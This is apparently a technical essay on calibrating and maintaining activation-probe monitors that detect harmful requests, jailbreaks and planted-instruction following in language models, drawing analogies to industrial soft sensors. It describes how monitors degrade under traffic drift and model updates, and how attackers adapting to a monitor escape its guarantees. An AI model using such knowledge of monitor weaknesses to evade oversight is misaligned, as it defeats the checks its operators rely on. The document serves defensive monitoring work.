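Researchers often pick a threshold by looking at the test results, which makes a monitor seem better than it would be in use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao instead fixed every threshold on separate calibration data, using the highest-scores method with 95 per cent confidence. The probes predicted whether an input was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would follow an instruction planted by an attacker, and whether an agent would fail a task in a web browser.

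| What the probe predicts | AUROC | False alarms and detections, 5% limit | False alarms and detections, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 0.94 | 1.0% and 50.0% | 2.0% and 64.6% |
| Refusal | 0.93 | 1.8% and 71.9% | 8.7% and 77.8% |
| Following a planted instruction (last token) | 0.80 | 0% and 5.3% | 18.7% and 52.6% |
| Following a planted instruction (average of tokens) | 0.92 | 0% and 0% | 0% and 10.5% |
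| Failing a browser task | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

In the experiment with planted instructions, the agent ran each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe runs set off the alarm, and as a detection if any of its unsafe runs did. The probe that averaged over tokens ranked individual runs well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5 per cent limit on false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe run.

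The last-token probe exceeded its 10 per cent limit on false alarms, with 14 in 75 test cases. Its threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 harmless calibration cases, which should have kept the false-alarm rate below 8.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2 per cent. The test used different user tasks from calibration, and harmless runs on those tasks apparently scored higher.

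For browser tasks, Gao had only 23 independent harmless calibration cases. The method needs 59 for a 5 per cent limit on false alarms and 29 for a 10 per cent limit, so it set no threshold. Gao rightly doesn't count the absence of false alarms as a success, since a monitor without a threshold never has any.

Gao also trained a version of the refusal probe to do well at low false-positive rates rather than overall. Its AUROC was lower (0.918 instead of 0.934), but at the 10 per cent limit it detected more refusals (81.1 instead of 77.8 per cent) with fewer false alarms. A developer who chose between the two probes by AUROC would have picked the worse one for that limit. However, a version trained for the 5 per cent limit detected far fewer refusals than the original, and Gao had already seen the test results, so the experiment only weakly suggests that such training can help.

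### When the guarantees fail

All the guarantees on false alarms assume that harmless conversations during use come from the same distribution as those in the calibration sample. The planted-instruction experiment shows how easily a new set of tasks can break this assumption. Changing the language model can also break it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), one false-positive rate rose from 1 to 15 per cent after an update.

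Wrong labels cause a different problem. To guarantee a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, a developer needs 29,956 harmless conversations. If the developer takes them from ordinary traffic without reading them, and one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the sample will contain about three harmful ones. The method sets the threshold at the highest score in the sample, which may well belong to one of these three. The monitor would then miss every attack with the same score or a lower one. The developer can largely prevent this by reading the few highest-scoring conversations in the sample before setting the threshold.

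Guarantees about a monitor's miss rate are harder to trust than guarantees about its false alarm rate. Ordinary users seldom try to set off a monitor, so a good sample of past harmless conversations can represent future ones. But attackers try to evade the monitor, and they can change their prompts after testing ends. A low miss rate on known attacks therefore doesn't guarantee a low miss rate against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

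## Keeping a monitor accurate as its use changes

A monitor that has passed every test can become inaccurate even if the language model it reads never changes. Users raise new topics and attackers find new methods, so the traffic gradually stops resembling the test cases. Soft sensors have the same problem, and plant engineers have several ways of correcting them while they run.

### Why soft sensors decay

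A soft sensor's coefficients describe the plant as it was when engineers collected the data. Later the catalyst loses activity, or deposits build up inside the equipment (fouling), and the same temperatures and flows then correspond to a different product. Slides from the Funatsu Laboratory also list new raw materials as a cause of this change. Seasons can matter too, because cooling water is warmer in summer, so a condenser needs more of it to do the same work.

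Some changes are sudden. Kim (2014), in *Statistical Modeling Method for Efficiency Improvement of Industrial Processes*, gives the examples of replacing a catalyst and cleaning equipment. Both improve the plant, but they can abruptly make a soft sensor inaccurate.

In *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, Kano and Ogawa report a 2009 survey in which 14 of 19 companies used soft sensors, three of them as a standard tool. The companies had 439 soft sensors, 331 of them for distillation. They used ordinary multiple regression for 293 and PLS for only 93, so Mitsubishi Chemical's preference for PLS was not typical.

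The problem reported most often in the survey was that soft sensors become less accurate as the process changes (29 per cent of answers), followed by the burden of collecting data (22 per cent) and the work of building the model (14 per cent). Changes in operating conditions and the difficulty of judging whether a soft sensor is reliable each accounted for 7 per cent. *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries* (Kano and Fujiwara, 2013) adds that individual pieces of equipment differ, which makes it harder to reuse a soft sensor on a second unit.

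Hardware instruments also need upkeep. Kano and Nakagawa cite an earlier questionnaire to 26 companies, in which the leading complaints about these instruments were time-consuming maintenance (27 per cent) and the need for calibration (21 per cent).

How hard a model is to maintain also affects whether it stays in use. Many Japanese companies tried neural networks as soft sensors in the 1990s, but *Evolution and Challenges of Virtual Sensing Technology* (Kano, 2023) reports that most of these have disappeared, partly because rebuilding them was so troublesome.

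### Bias update

The simplest repair is to add a correction b to the soft sensor's estimate ŷ. When the laboratory reports an assay y, the engineer compares it with the estimate for the time of the sample and updates the correction:

new b = b + α[y − (ŷ + b)]

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct at once. Suppose a purity formula has begun to read 0.4 points too high, α is 0.5, and the third assay is faulty, reading 1 point too high.

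| Assay | Formula's estimate ŷ | Corrected estimate | Laboratory result | New correction b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.6 | −0.3 |
| 3 (faulty) | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.7 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 99.2 | 99.35 | 98.8 | −0.125 |

The first two assays move the correction towards the right value of −0.4. The faulty assay then moves it in the wrong direction, and every estimate is 0.55 points too high until the next assay. Product with a true purity of 98.6 per cent would appear to be 99.15 per cent pure and to meet a 99 per cent specification. With α = 1, the error would have been one point.

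This update is a Kalman filter with a constant gain, applied to a bias that wanders. A smaller α reduces the effect of bad assays but makes the correction slower to follow a real change. If assays have a random error of 0.3 points, that error alone makes the correction fluctuate by 0.3 points with α = 1 and by about 0.17 with α = 0.5.

A bias update can't correct a change in slope. If y = 2x has become y = 3x, as in the earlier example, an assay at x = 1 leads to a correction of +1 (with α = 1). At x = 2, the corrected estimate is 5 instead of 6. At x = 0, where the old formula was still right, the corrected estimate is wrong by 1.

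### Moving windows and recursive PLS

Engineers have to refit the coefficients to follow a change of slope. With a moving window, they add each new assay and its inputs to the data, drop the oldest pair and fit the model again. Kim cites a steel process that had used a moving window successfully for more than seven years.

However, the window discards data from rare conditions. With one assay a day and a window of 60 assays, the model is fitted only to the last two months of data. If the plant ran at high load throughout, the window contains no data from low load, and the estimates may be poor on the day the load drops. A longer window keeps more data but makes the model slower to adapt.

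Recursive PLS lets old data fade instead of dropping them all at once. One way to do this is to store two summaries of the data, S and s, which contain everything PLS needs to calculate its coefficients. Each new assay y, with its inputs x, changes them as follows (with x and y as deviations from their averages):

S = λS + xxᵀ

s = λs + xy

The engineer then runs PLS on the new summaries. The forgetting factor λ is slightly below 1. If it is 0.95, an assay from 60 updates ago has 4.6 per cent of the weight of the latest one, and all the data together have the same total weight as 20 new assays.

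Kano and Ogawa describe three ways recursive methods fail. An abnormal sample damages the model. If the plant stays in a narrow range for a while, the model adapts too closely to that range and stops working outside it. Recursive methods also can't cope with abrupt changes. On a gasoline column at Showa Denko's Oita plant, engineers updated a recursive PLS model every 24 hours with a laboratory measurement of aromatic compounds. After about 100 days, a compressor's pressure changed, and the estimates were biased from then on.

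A Kalman filter can update the coefficients too, if they are treated as the hidden state. In *Physical-Statistical Hybrid Model for MIRROR PLANT*, a report from the control-system maker Yokogawa, Nakaya and Li tested such a filter on a process that makes hydrogen from methane. It worked well while a gas chromatograph supplied reference values. Without those values, there were no errors to use for updating the coefficients, and a just-in-time model did better.

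### Just-in-time models

A just-in-time model has no permanent coefficients. The engineer stores past inputs together with their assays. When a new reading arrives, the software measures its distance d from every stored case and gives each case a weight:

weight = exp[−d / (φσ)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the distances, and φ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. With σ = 1 and φ = 0.5, a case at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. The software then fits a PLS model to the weighted cases, calculates one estimate and discards the model. If the plant suddenly returns to conditions it last ran under a year ago, the cases from that time immediately get high weights.

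Showa Denko put such a model on the gasoline column at Oita, where it replaced a PLS model that used a bias update. Kim reports that the database always kept 395 core samples, collected over a year, along with the 30 newest. The core samples kept data on rare conditions from being lost. More accurate estimates let the plant run closer to its limit, which cut operating costs by about 0.6 per cent. The published results for the two models come from different months, which makes the comparison less reliable. But the system had been running for more than two years when Kim wrote, and Kano says that several of the company's soft sensors from that period were still in use in 2023. Kano cautions that the method doesn't suit every process.

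The closest cases may not be the most relevant. Another version therefore also uses the SPE statistic to check whether the inputs vary together in the same way as in the new reading. In a test on 300 days of data from the same column, this version's typical error was 0.90 percentage points, compared with 1.33 for recursive PLS.

Neither version can detect that an old case is out of date if its inputs look the same as those of a new reading. If all the cases at Oita were equally close to a new reading, the 30 newest would have only 7 per cent of the total weight. If the relation between inputs and product changed, the estimate would still mostly reflect the old relation.

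### Updates that hide a fault

Suppose a chromatograph drifts upwards by 0.1 points a week and a daily bias update corrects the soft sensor to match it. After ten weeks both read about 1 point too high. Kamohara and colleagues used disagreement between the two to detect a faulty chromatograph, but here the updates have removed that disagreement.

Engineers can guard against this by keeping an unchanged copy of the original soft sensor and plotting the correction b over time. In this example, b would have risen by a point, which is a reason to test the chromatograph against a known mixture. Recursive PLS would spread the same drift over many coefficients, where it is harder to notice.

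It also helps to update only when there is a reason. *Adaptive Soft Sensor Modeling Method for Time-varying and Multi-Dimensional Chemical Processes* (Li and Dai, 2021) applies a t-test to recent errors to judge whether the soft sensor has deteriorated. *Multiple Adaptive Mechanisms for Data-driven Soft Sensors* (Bakirov, Gabrys and Fay) reports benefits from choosing flexibly among several kinds of update instead of always applying them in the same order. Both methods still depend on accurate assays.

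### New inputs or a new relation

A monitor can become inaccurate because its inputs change or because the relation between its inputs and the target property changes. Range checks such as T² and SPE can detect only changes in the inputs.

Suppose users send the same requests in two weeks, including 50 about an obscure function in server software. In the first week the requests are harmless. By the second, attackers have discovered that the function lets them break into the server, and the 50 requests are part of an attack. The language model is the same, so its activations are identical in both weeks, and nothing calculated from them can reveal the change. A reviewer who knows about the attack would label the 50 requests differently in the second week.

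Repairing some failures caused by new inputs also requires labels. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studied a probe that judges whether a video model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, the probe's accuracy was 13.8 per cent at the old threshold and 86.8 per cent at one chosen with labels from the new data. Two common corrections that need no labels could not have fixed this. One starts from the share of cases the probe flags, which the bad threshold had already distorted. The other, temperature scaling, makes the probabilities more or less extreme without moving any case across the threshold.

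The repair may be less impressive than it looks, because the two accuracies add up to almost exactly 100 per cent. If about 86 per cent of the cases belonged to one class, a threshold that put every case in the smaller class would be about 14 per cent accurate, and one that put every case in the larger class would be about 86 per cent accurate. A developer who resets a threshold should therefore check misses and false alarms separately.

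Correcting a model on a fixed schedule can also make its predictions worse. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested models that predict clicks on advertisements and found, contrary to its hypothesis, that their errors did not grow steadily with time. In one test, all three models predicted too few clicks on Sunday and Monday and too many by Wednesday, so a correction based on the first two days would have made Wednesday's predictions worse. Recalibrating on recent data usually helped when a model was miscalibrated, but it sometimes hurt.

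### Evidence on changing traffic

No published study seems to have followed an activation probe on real traffic over months. The available evidence comes from tests on different kinds of input and from detectors that read text.

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary traffic from one Google product and tested them on traffic from another. When they applied published jailbreaks to the short attacks, the averaged linear probe missed 70.5 per cent of them, up from 13.7 per cent, while the selected probe with 10-token windows missed 2.4 per cent, down from 8.6 per cent. A new style of attack can therefore make one probe miss far more attacks without harming another, but the test doesn't show how quickly such styles appear.

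A probe can also depend on something that is bound to change. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model's knowledge of a fact is outdated. Without special controls, a probe partly detected which year the prompt mentioned. Its readings could then drift just because users start writing "2027".

The best evidence on how accuracy changes over time comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A text classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. The paper then compares classifiers that were never retrained with ones retrained every week on either true labels or their own predictions. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false-positive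 rate of 1 per cent.

| Classifier | Never retrained | Retrained on true labels | Retrained on its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with 3 billion parameters, all weights trained | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama, all weights trained | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Small classifier on a frozen Llama | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

The setup in the last row is the closest to an activation probe, because only the small classifier on top of the model is trained. Retraining it on its own labels did not help, and the slight drop in performance could be chance, since the experiment was run only once. With true labels, it was the best of the three. When a classifier labels its own training data, each attack it misses is labeled harmless in the next round of training.

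Self-labelling worked for the large classifier, but even that classifier depended on gradual change. It caught only 9 per cent of the prompts from one automated attack and 12 per cent from another, both absent from its data. Real traffic may also change at a different pace from the traffic in the study. Most of the jailbreaks came from a simulation in which each of 76 prompts appeared more or less often depending on its popularity on a website. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector and that the correct label for a prompt never changes, which rules out cases like the server software.

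### Choosing which conversations to label

Reviewers usually label the alarms first, since most of the known harm is there, but they can't learn from those labels what the monitor missed.

Suppose a monitor checks a million conversations a month. Last month 100 were harmful. The monitor caught 70 of them and raised 1,000 false alarms. This month attackers add 100 conversations that use a new method, and the monitor misses them all. Reviewers again see 70 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, even though the detection rate has fallen from 70 to 35 per cent. Retraining on the labelled alarms wouldn't help, because they contain no example of the new method.

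A random sample of the unflagged conversations can reveal misses, because any conversation can be selected whatever its score. But with 130 misses among 998,930 unflagged conversations, reviewers would have to label about 23,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one.

A better plan is to sample more heavily where misses are likely and correct for this afterwards. If reviewers label one conversation in ten from some group, each harmful one they find counts as ten. Suppose 100 of the 130 misses have scores just below the threshold. A typical result would be:

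| Group | Conversations | Labelled | Harmful ones found | Each counts as | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 1,070 | 1,070 | 70 | 1 | 70 |
| Next 10,000 by score | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| All others | 988,930 | 2,000 | 0 | about 494 | 0 |

The estimated detection rate is 70 out of 170, or 41 per cent. Finding ten harmful conversations in the second group could be partly luck, but a cautious estimate is still at least 48 in that group, so the detection rate can't be much above 59 per cent. The 4,070 labels are therefore enough to show that the rate has fallen from 70 per cent.

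The estimate for the last group is still imprecise. Finding no harmful conversations in a sample of 2,000 is compatible with a harmful share of 0.15 per cent, which would be nearly 1,500 conversations across the group. The sample can show that the monitor has got worse, but not by how much. Wrongly labelling one harmless conversation as harmful would add 494 conversations to the estimate, so a second reviewer should check every harmful label in this group.

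Developers can narrow the search with a signal that doesn't depend on the probe. Piet and colleagues looked for prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from the model. They replaced the harmful request in each prompt with ten known harmful requests, one at a time, and counted the kinds of harm in the model's answers. If they found five or more, they labelled the prompt a jailbreak. This method caught 40 per cent of the prompts from one automated attack and 59 per cent from the other. They didn't use their own detector to pick the candidates because it would have left out the attacks it missed. Reviewers can label most of what such a signal picks out, as long as they also keep sampling at random from the rest.

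Uncertain cases near the threshold are good to give to people, but they make poor training data on their own. When Piet and colleagues retrained their large classifier on only the most uncertain half of its self-labelled data, it caught 97.8 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8 per cent when they used all the data.

When developers retrain a probe, they can copy the database at Oita by keeping a permanent core of old attacks and adding the newest labelled cases. The probe is then less likely to lose its ability to detect an attack that nobody has tried for a year. Developers also need to avoid updates that hide a problem. Suppose a team automatically resets the threshold each week so that 0.1 per cent of conversations set off the alarm. If a wave of attacks raises that share to 0.3 per cent, the reset removes two thirds of the alarms when reviewers most need them. A safer rule is to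 change the threshold only after labelling a sample of the extra alarms.

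## Revalidating the monitor after the model is updated

During a shutdown, engineers may fit new trays in a distillation column and leave the thermometers and the soft sensor unchanged. When the plant restarts, the same temperatures may correspond to a different purity. A bias update can remove a constant error, but only after some assays have arrived. US emission rules require recertification after a change this large.

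Developers often update language models by releasing new versions, training existing ones further (fine-tuning), or storing the weights with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run (quantization). A probe that isn't refitted after an update still computes its score, s = w·h + b, from the model's activations h using the old w and b. If the update changes the activations for a text from h to h + d, the score changes by w·d. The size of d is a poor guide to its effect on the monitor, because a small change along w can set off false alarms while a large change perpendicular to w leaves the score the same.

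Unlike plant engineers, developers can run the same text through the old model and the new one, so in this respect an update is more like replacing a laboratory spectrometer. A calibration for near-infrared spectra is generally valid only for the spectrometer that supplied its data, according to *Miniaturized NIR Spectroscopy in Food Analysis and Quality Control*. Chemists can measure the same samples on both instruments and calculate a correction, which is one of two approaches described in *Calibration Transfer Based on Affine Invariance for NIR without Transfer Standards*. For a language model, stored prompts can serve as the samples.

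### Ranking after twelve kinds of update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the probes, without retraining them, after twelve kinds of model update. Five were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Duan trained adapters on general instructions, on refusing unsafe requests and on removing personal information from text, and tested each adapter both kept separate and merged into the model's weights. The seventh LoRA update was a refusal adapter trained on an already quantized model, a method called QLoRA.

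The four monitors were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among safe ones that only sound unsafe. Duan trained the probes on activations at the last token of the prompt, at six layers, and trained each probe five times. This makes 2,880 combinations, but three of the quantized versions weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a large drop and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

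| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
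| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights rather than from how the operator serves the model. The figure for QLoRA may be higher partly because of the training data, since it covers only refusal training, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of training.

The monitors differed as much as the updates did. This table combines all twelve updates:

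| Monitor | Large drops | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones | 7.9% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

The personal-information monitor may have done worst partly because two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning taught the models to handle personal information differently. The high-stakes monitor's detection rate fell the most at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, although its AUROC hardly changed. Its test prompts came from synthetic templates, so the exact figures may not apply to real conversations.

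In most cases the updated model still contained the information. Duan fitted new probes to the updated activations in 42 combinations, and the new probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. The old w no longer matched the direction in which the model represented the property.

Monitors that read the model's responses may degrade more after an update than those that read prompts. In a check of 12 combinations, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the response and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt. None of the four monitors was designed to detect deception, so it's unclear how well a deception probe would work after the same updates.

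An operator with many monitors may not be able to recheck all of them at once, so Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage. It uses only information available beforehand, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. An operator with time to recheck 30 per cent of the probes would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in accuracy by following the predictions than by using simpler ways of choosing. For a language model absent from the training data, the predictions were only slightly better than a lookup table. Duan recommends using them to decide what to check first, not to skip checks.

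*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that 4-bit quantization lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 0.036 on a model with 3 billion parameters but by only 0.002 on one with 7 billion. Quantization may therefore be less safe for small models. Fine-tuning on refusals lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 on average, even though the study used the same collection of safe and unsafe prompts that had given Duan the most stable monitor. Part of the difference could be because Duan reports medians, while Bakker and Louizos report means.

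A much heavier update can also leave a probe's ranking of prompts almost intact. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applied probes trained on four base models to chat models and to reasoning models trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction that separated unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation by an angle θ were the only change, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, or 87 per cent at 30 degrees. Yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. An operator could easily conclude from this that the old monitor is ready for the new model.

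### The same probes at a fixed threshold

Shire and Kim tested this conclusion by keeping both the probe and the threshold unchanged. They set each threshold so that about 1 per cent of harmless prompts would raise an alarm, replaced the model with a later release or training stage, and counted alarms again. Their main results come from 18 comparisons covering 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They call the threshold damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or at least halves.

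The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so Duan's criteria would have passed all 18. These are some of the updates:

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection rate, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to its chat version | 17.4 | 39.6% and 79.1% | 0.917 and 0.911 |
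| Gemma 2 9B to its chat version | 6.8 | 41.3% and 68.1% | 0.920 and 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42.0% and 57.0% | 0.916 and 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B to its chat version | 1.6 | 37.1% and 42.7% | 0.909 and 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% and 36.5% | 0.978 and 0.973 |
| Tülu 3 8B, last training stage | 0.9 | 82.8% and 81.4% | 0.987 and 0.987 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. (The multiplier is averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data, so it doesn't exactly equal the ratio of these two averages.) Reviewers would notice within a day that there were fifteen times as many false alarms. The change in the fifth row is more dangerous because the monitor would raise fewer alarms while missing almost two thirds of harmful prompts, up from about a quarter.

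Damage was more common in the group made up mainly of updates that turned base models into chat models, where eight of the nine comparisons showed it. In the other group, which mostly covered updates to existing chat models, three of nine did. But the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not be the reason. Loosening the target to 5 per cent false positives reduced the number of damaged comparisons from 11 to six of the 18.

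Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one model themselves. After only 25 training steps on safety data, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. The difference comes from the term w·d. At the layer the probe used, training on the safety data moved the average harmless prompt by about 51 units, where one unit is a standard deviation of a single activation. Only 4 per cent of that movement, or about 2 units, was along w. Training on the general data moved it by 29 units, with almost nothing along w. Safety training can thus cause an old probe to score harmless prompts as more harmful. This comparison is based on one training run for each type of data.

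### Why the two studies found different changes in AUROC

More than 40 per cent of Duan's fine-tuned combinations had a large drop in AUROC, but none of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons did. Shire and Kim say they can't explain the difference, though there are some plausible reasons.

Shire and Kim chose the best layer for each model, while Duan included six fixed layers regardless of quality. Shire and Kim also saw AUROC fall, by up to 0.106, at layers other than the best one. They trained their probes on 3,200 prompts, while Duan used about 600 at most.

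Perhaps more importantly, Shire and Kim averaged the activations over the prompt, whereas Duan used only the last token. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared these positions using probes for a text's authorship. The probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read the text itself, but only partially when they read the last position, where the model forms its answer. When Shire and Kim repeated their later comparisons using the last position, AUROC fell by at most 0.048. A developer who expects frequent updates therefore has a reason to average over tokens, though the averaged probes still needed new thresholds.

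### How a shift escapes the AUROC

AUROC compares harmful scores with harmless ones, so raising every score by the same amount doesn't change it. But more scores then exceed the threshold, which hasn't moved.

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Let harmful scores have the same spread and a mean of 2.5. An update might then change the scores in these ways:

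| Effect of the update on all scores | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 57% | 0.96 |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 3.4% | 75% | 0.96 |
| Down by half a standard deviation | 0.24% | 37% | 0.96 |
| Multiplied by 1.25 | 3.1% | 74% | 0.96 |

After the upward shift, a harmless score needs to be only 1.83 standard deviations above its new average to raise an alarm, and 3.4 per cent of harmless scores are that high. The rise to 15.12 per cent on Mistral would correspond to a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations. The operator could have detected just as much before the update by lowering the threshold, so the apparent improvement in detection is not a gain.

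A shift is also easier to repair than a loss of signal. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) simulated both. A shift left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5 to 55.0 per cent. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91 per cent of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17 to 37 per cent of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened relative to the noise.

Real updates change both the average and the spread of the scores. In a test with predictions recorded in advance, Shire and Kim tried to explain the new false-positive rates in 63 combinations of update and layer. Estimates based on the change in average alone came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 73 per cent of the combinations, and estimates based on both average and spread did so in 90.5 per cent. Among the 22 combinations in which the rate had clearly changed, estimates based on both were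 that close in 77 per cent. These calculations used scores from the updated model, so they can explain a change in the false-positive rate but can't forecast it before the update exists.

### Checking the false-positive rate without new labels

The average and spread also give a quick check. The developer runs the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold through the updated model and calculates

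G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of the prompts' scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same statistics after it. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so G estimates the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one. Shire and Kim raise a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example of the upward shift, G is 3.4. If the standard deviation had also grown by 20 per cent, G would be 6.4.

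The check needs no new labels, because the developer already knows the stored prompts are harmless. Shire and Kim compared it with three alternatives on 156 combinations of update and layer. Their AUROC rule triggers a warning if AUROC falls by 0.05 or ends below 0.70. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test triggers one for any significant difference between the old and new score distributions.

| Check | Damaged thresholds flagged | Undamaged thresholds passed |
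|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated ratio G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts at or above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Simply counting alarms did about as well as the formula. Counting also doesn't assume that the scores are normal, which matters more at very low false-positive rates, because they depend on the far end of the distribution. But it needs many prompts. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number:

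n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

where p is the false-positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error, with roughly 95 per cent confidence. Measuring a rate of 1 per cent to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 harmless prompts, and a rate of 0.1 per cent takes 64,000. The 1,000 prompts that Shire and Kim used in their first group of comparisons measure a 1 per cent rate only to within about 63 per cent. This is enough to notice a fifteenfold rise but not to confirm that a rate has stayed on target.

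### Re-setting the threshold

The easiest fix is to choose a new threshold, T, from the updated model's scores on harmless prompts. If the target false-positive rate is 1 per cent and the developer has 6,400 prompts, the new threshold is the 64th-highest score. Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 stored prompts in their first group of nine comparisons, most of them between a base model and its chat version. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

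A new threshold doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. On Mistral, the rate was 39.6 per cent before the update and 79.1 per cent just after it, when the monitor was also flagging 15 per cent of harmless prompts. With the new threshold, it was 35.1 per cent. In most of the other comparisons, the rate ended up close to or above its old value.

If a monitor has several thresholds, such as one for escalating and one for blocking, each threshold needs this repair. Berlin instead refits the whole scale at every release, using harmless examples, so that a calibrated score of 0.3 always means a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and 0.5 always means 0.1 per cent. Teams that use the scores can then keep their settings. In a test on credit-card fraud, false-positive rates on new data were within 2.3 per cent of their targets, for targets as low as 0.1 per cent. Berlin stresses that a detector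 that had stopped catching fraud would still fit the scale perfectly, so developers have to test detection separately.

The harmless prompts must resemble the traffic in service, as they had to when the threshold was first set. The developer could instead use unlabelled traffic and choose a new T that flags the same share of it as before. Shire and Kim found that this worked when 1 per cent of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5 per cent between the two, the new threshold was much too high, and the detection rate fell to between 20 and 23 per cent in seven of the nine comparisons.

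### Restandardising the activations

Many probes first standardise each activation by subtracting its average over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. After an update, a developer can recalculate these averages and standard deviations and keep w, b and T.

The choice of prompts is critical. Shire and Kim got false-positive rates between 1.01 and 1.71 times the target with the original training prompts, half of which were harmful. With ordinary traffic, of which 1 per cent was harmful, the rates were about 5 to 24 times the target, and in eight of nine comparisons the result was worse than doing nothing.

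The cause is a change in the zero point. Suppose harmless prompts in the balanced training set scored −1 on average and harmful ones +1, so the overall average was 0. If the developer recalculates the averages from traffic that is almost all harmless, harmless prompts will score about 0 on average, an increase of about 1, while T stays the same.

### Realigning the activations

Neither of these repairs helps much if w points in the wrong direction. Realignment addresses this by mapping the new model's activations to the old model's and applying the old probe to the result. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix A so that A times the new activations is as close as possible to the old ones.

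Chemists use the same method under the name direct standardization. *Instant quantification of sugars in milk tablets using near-infrared spectroscopy* gives the formula

Xₘ = Xₛ × F

where the rows of Xₛ are the spectra to convert, Xₘ contains the matching spectra in the form the calibration expects, and F is the fitted matrix. That study used it to reconcile spectra of milk tablets with those of milk powder.

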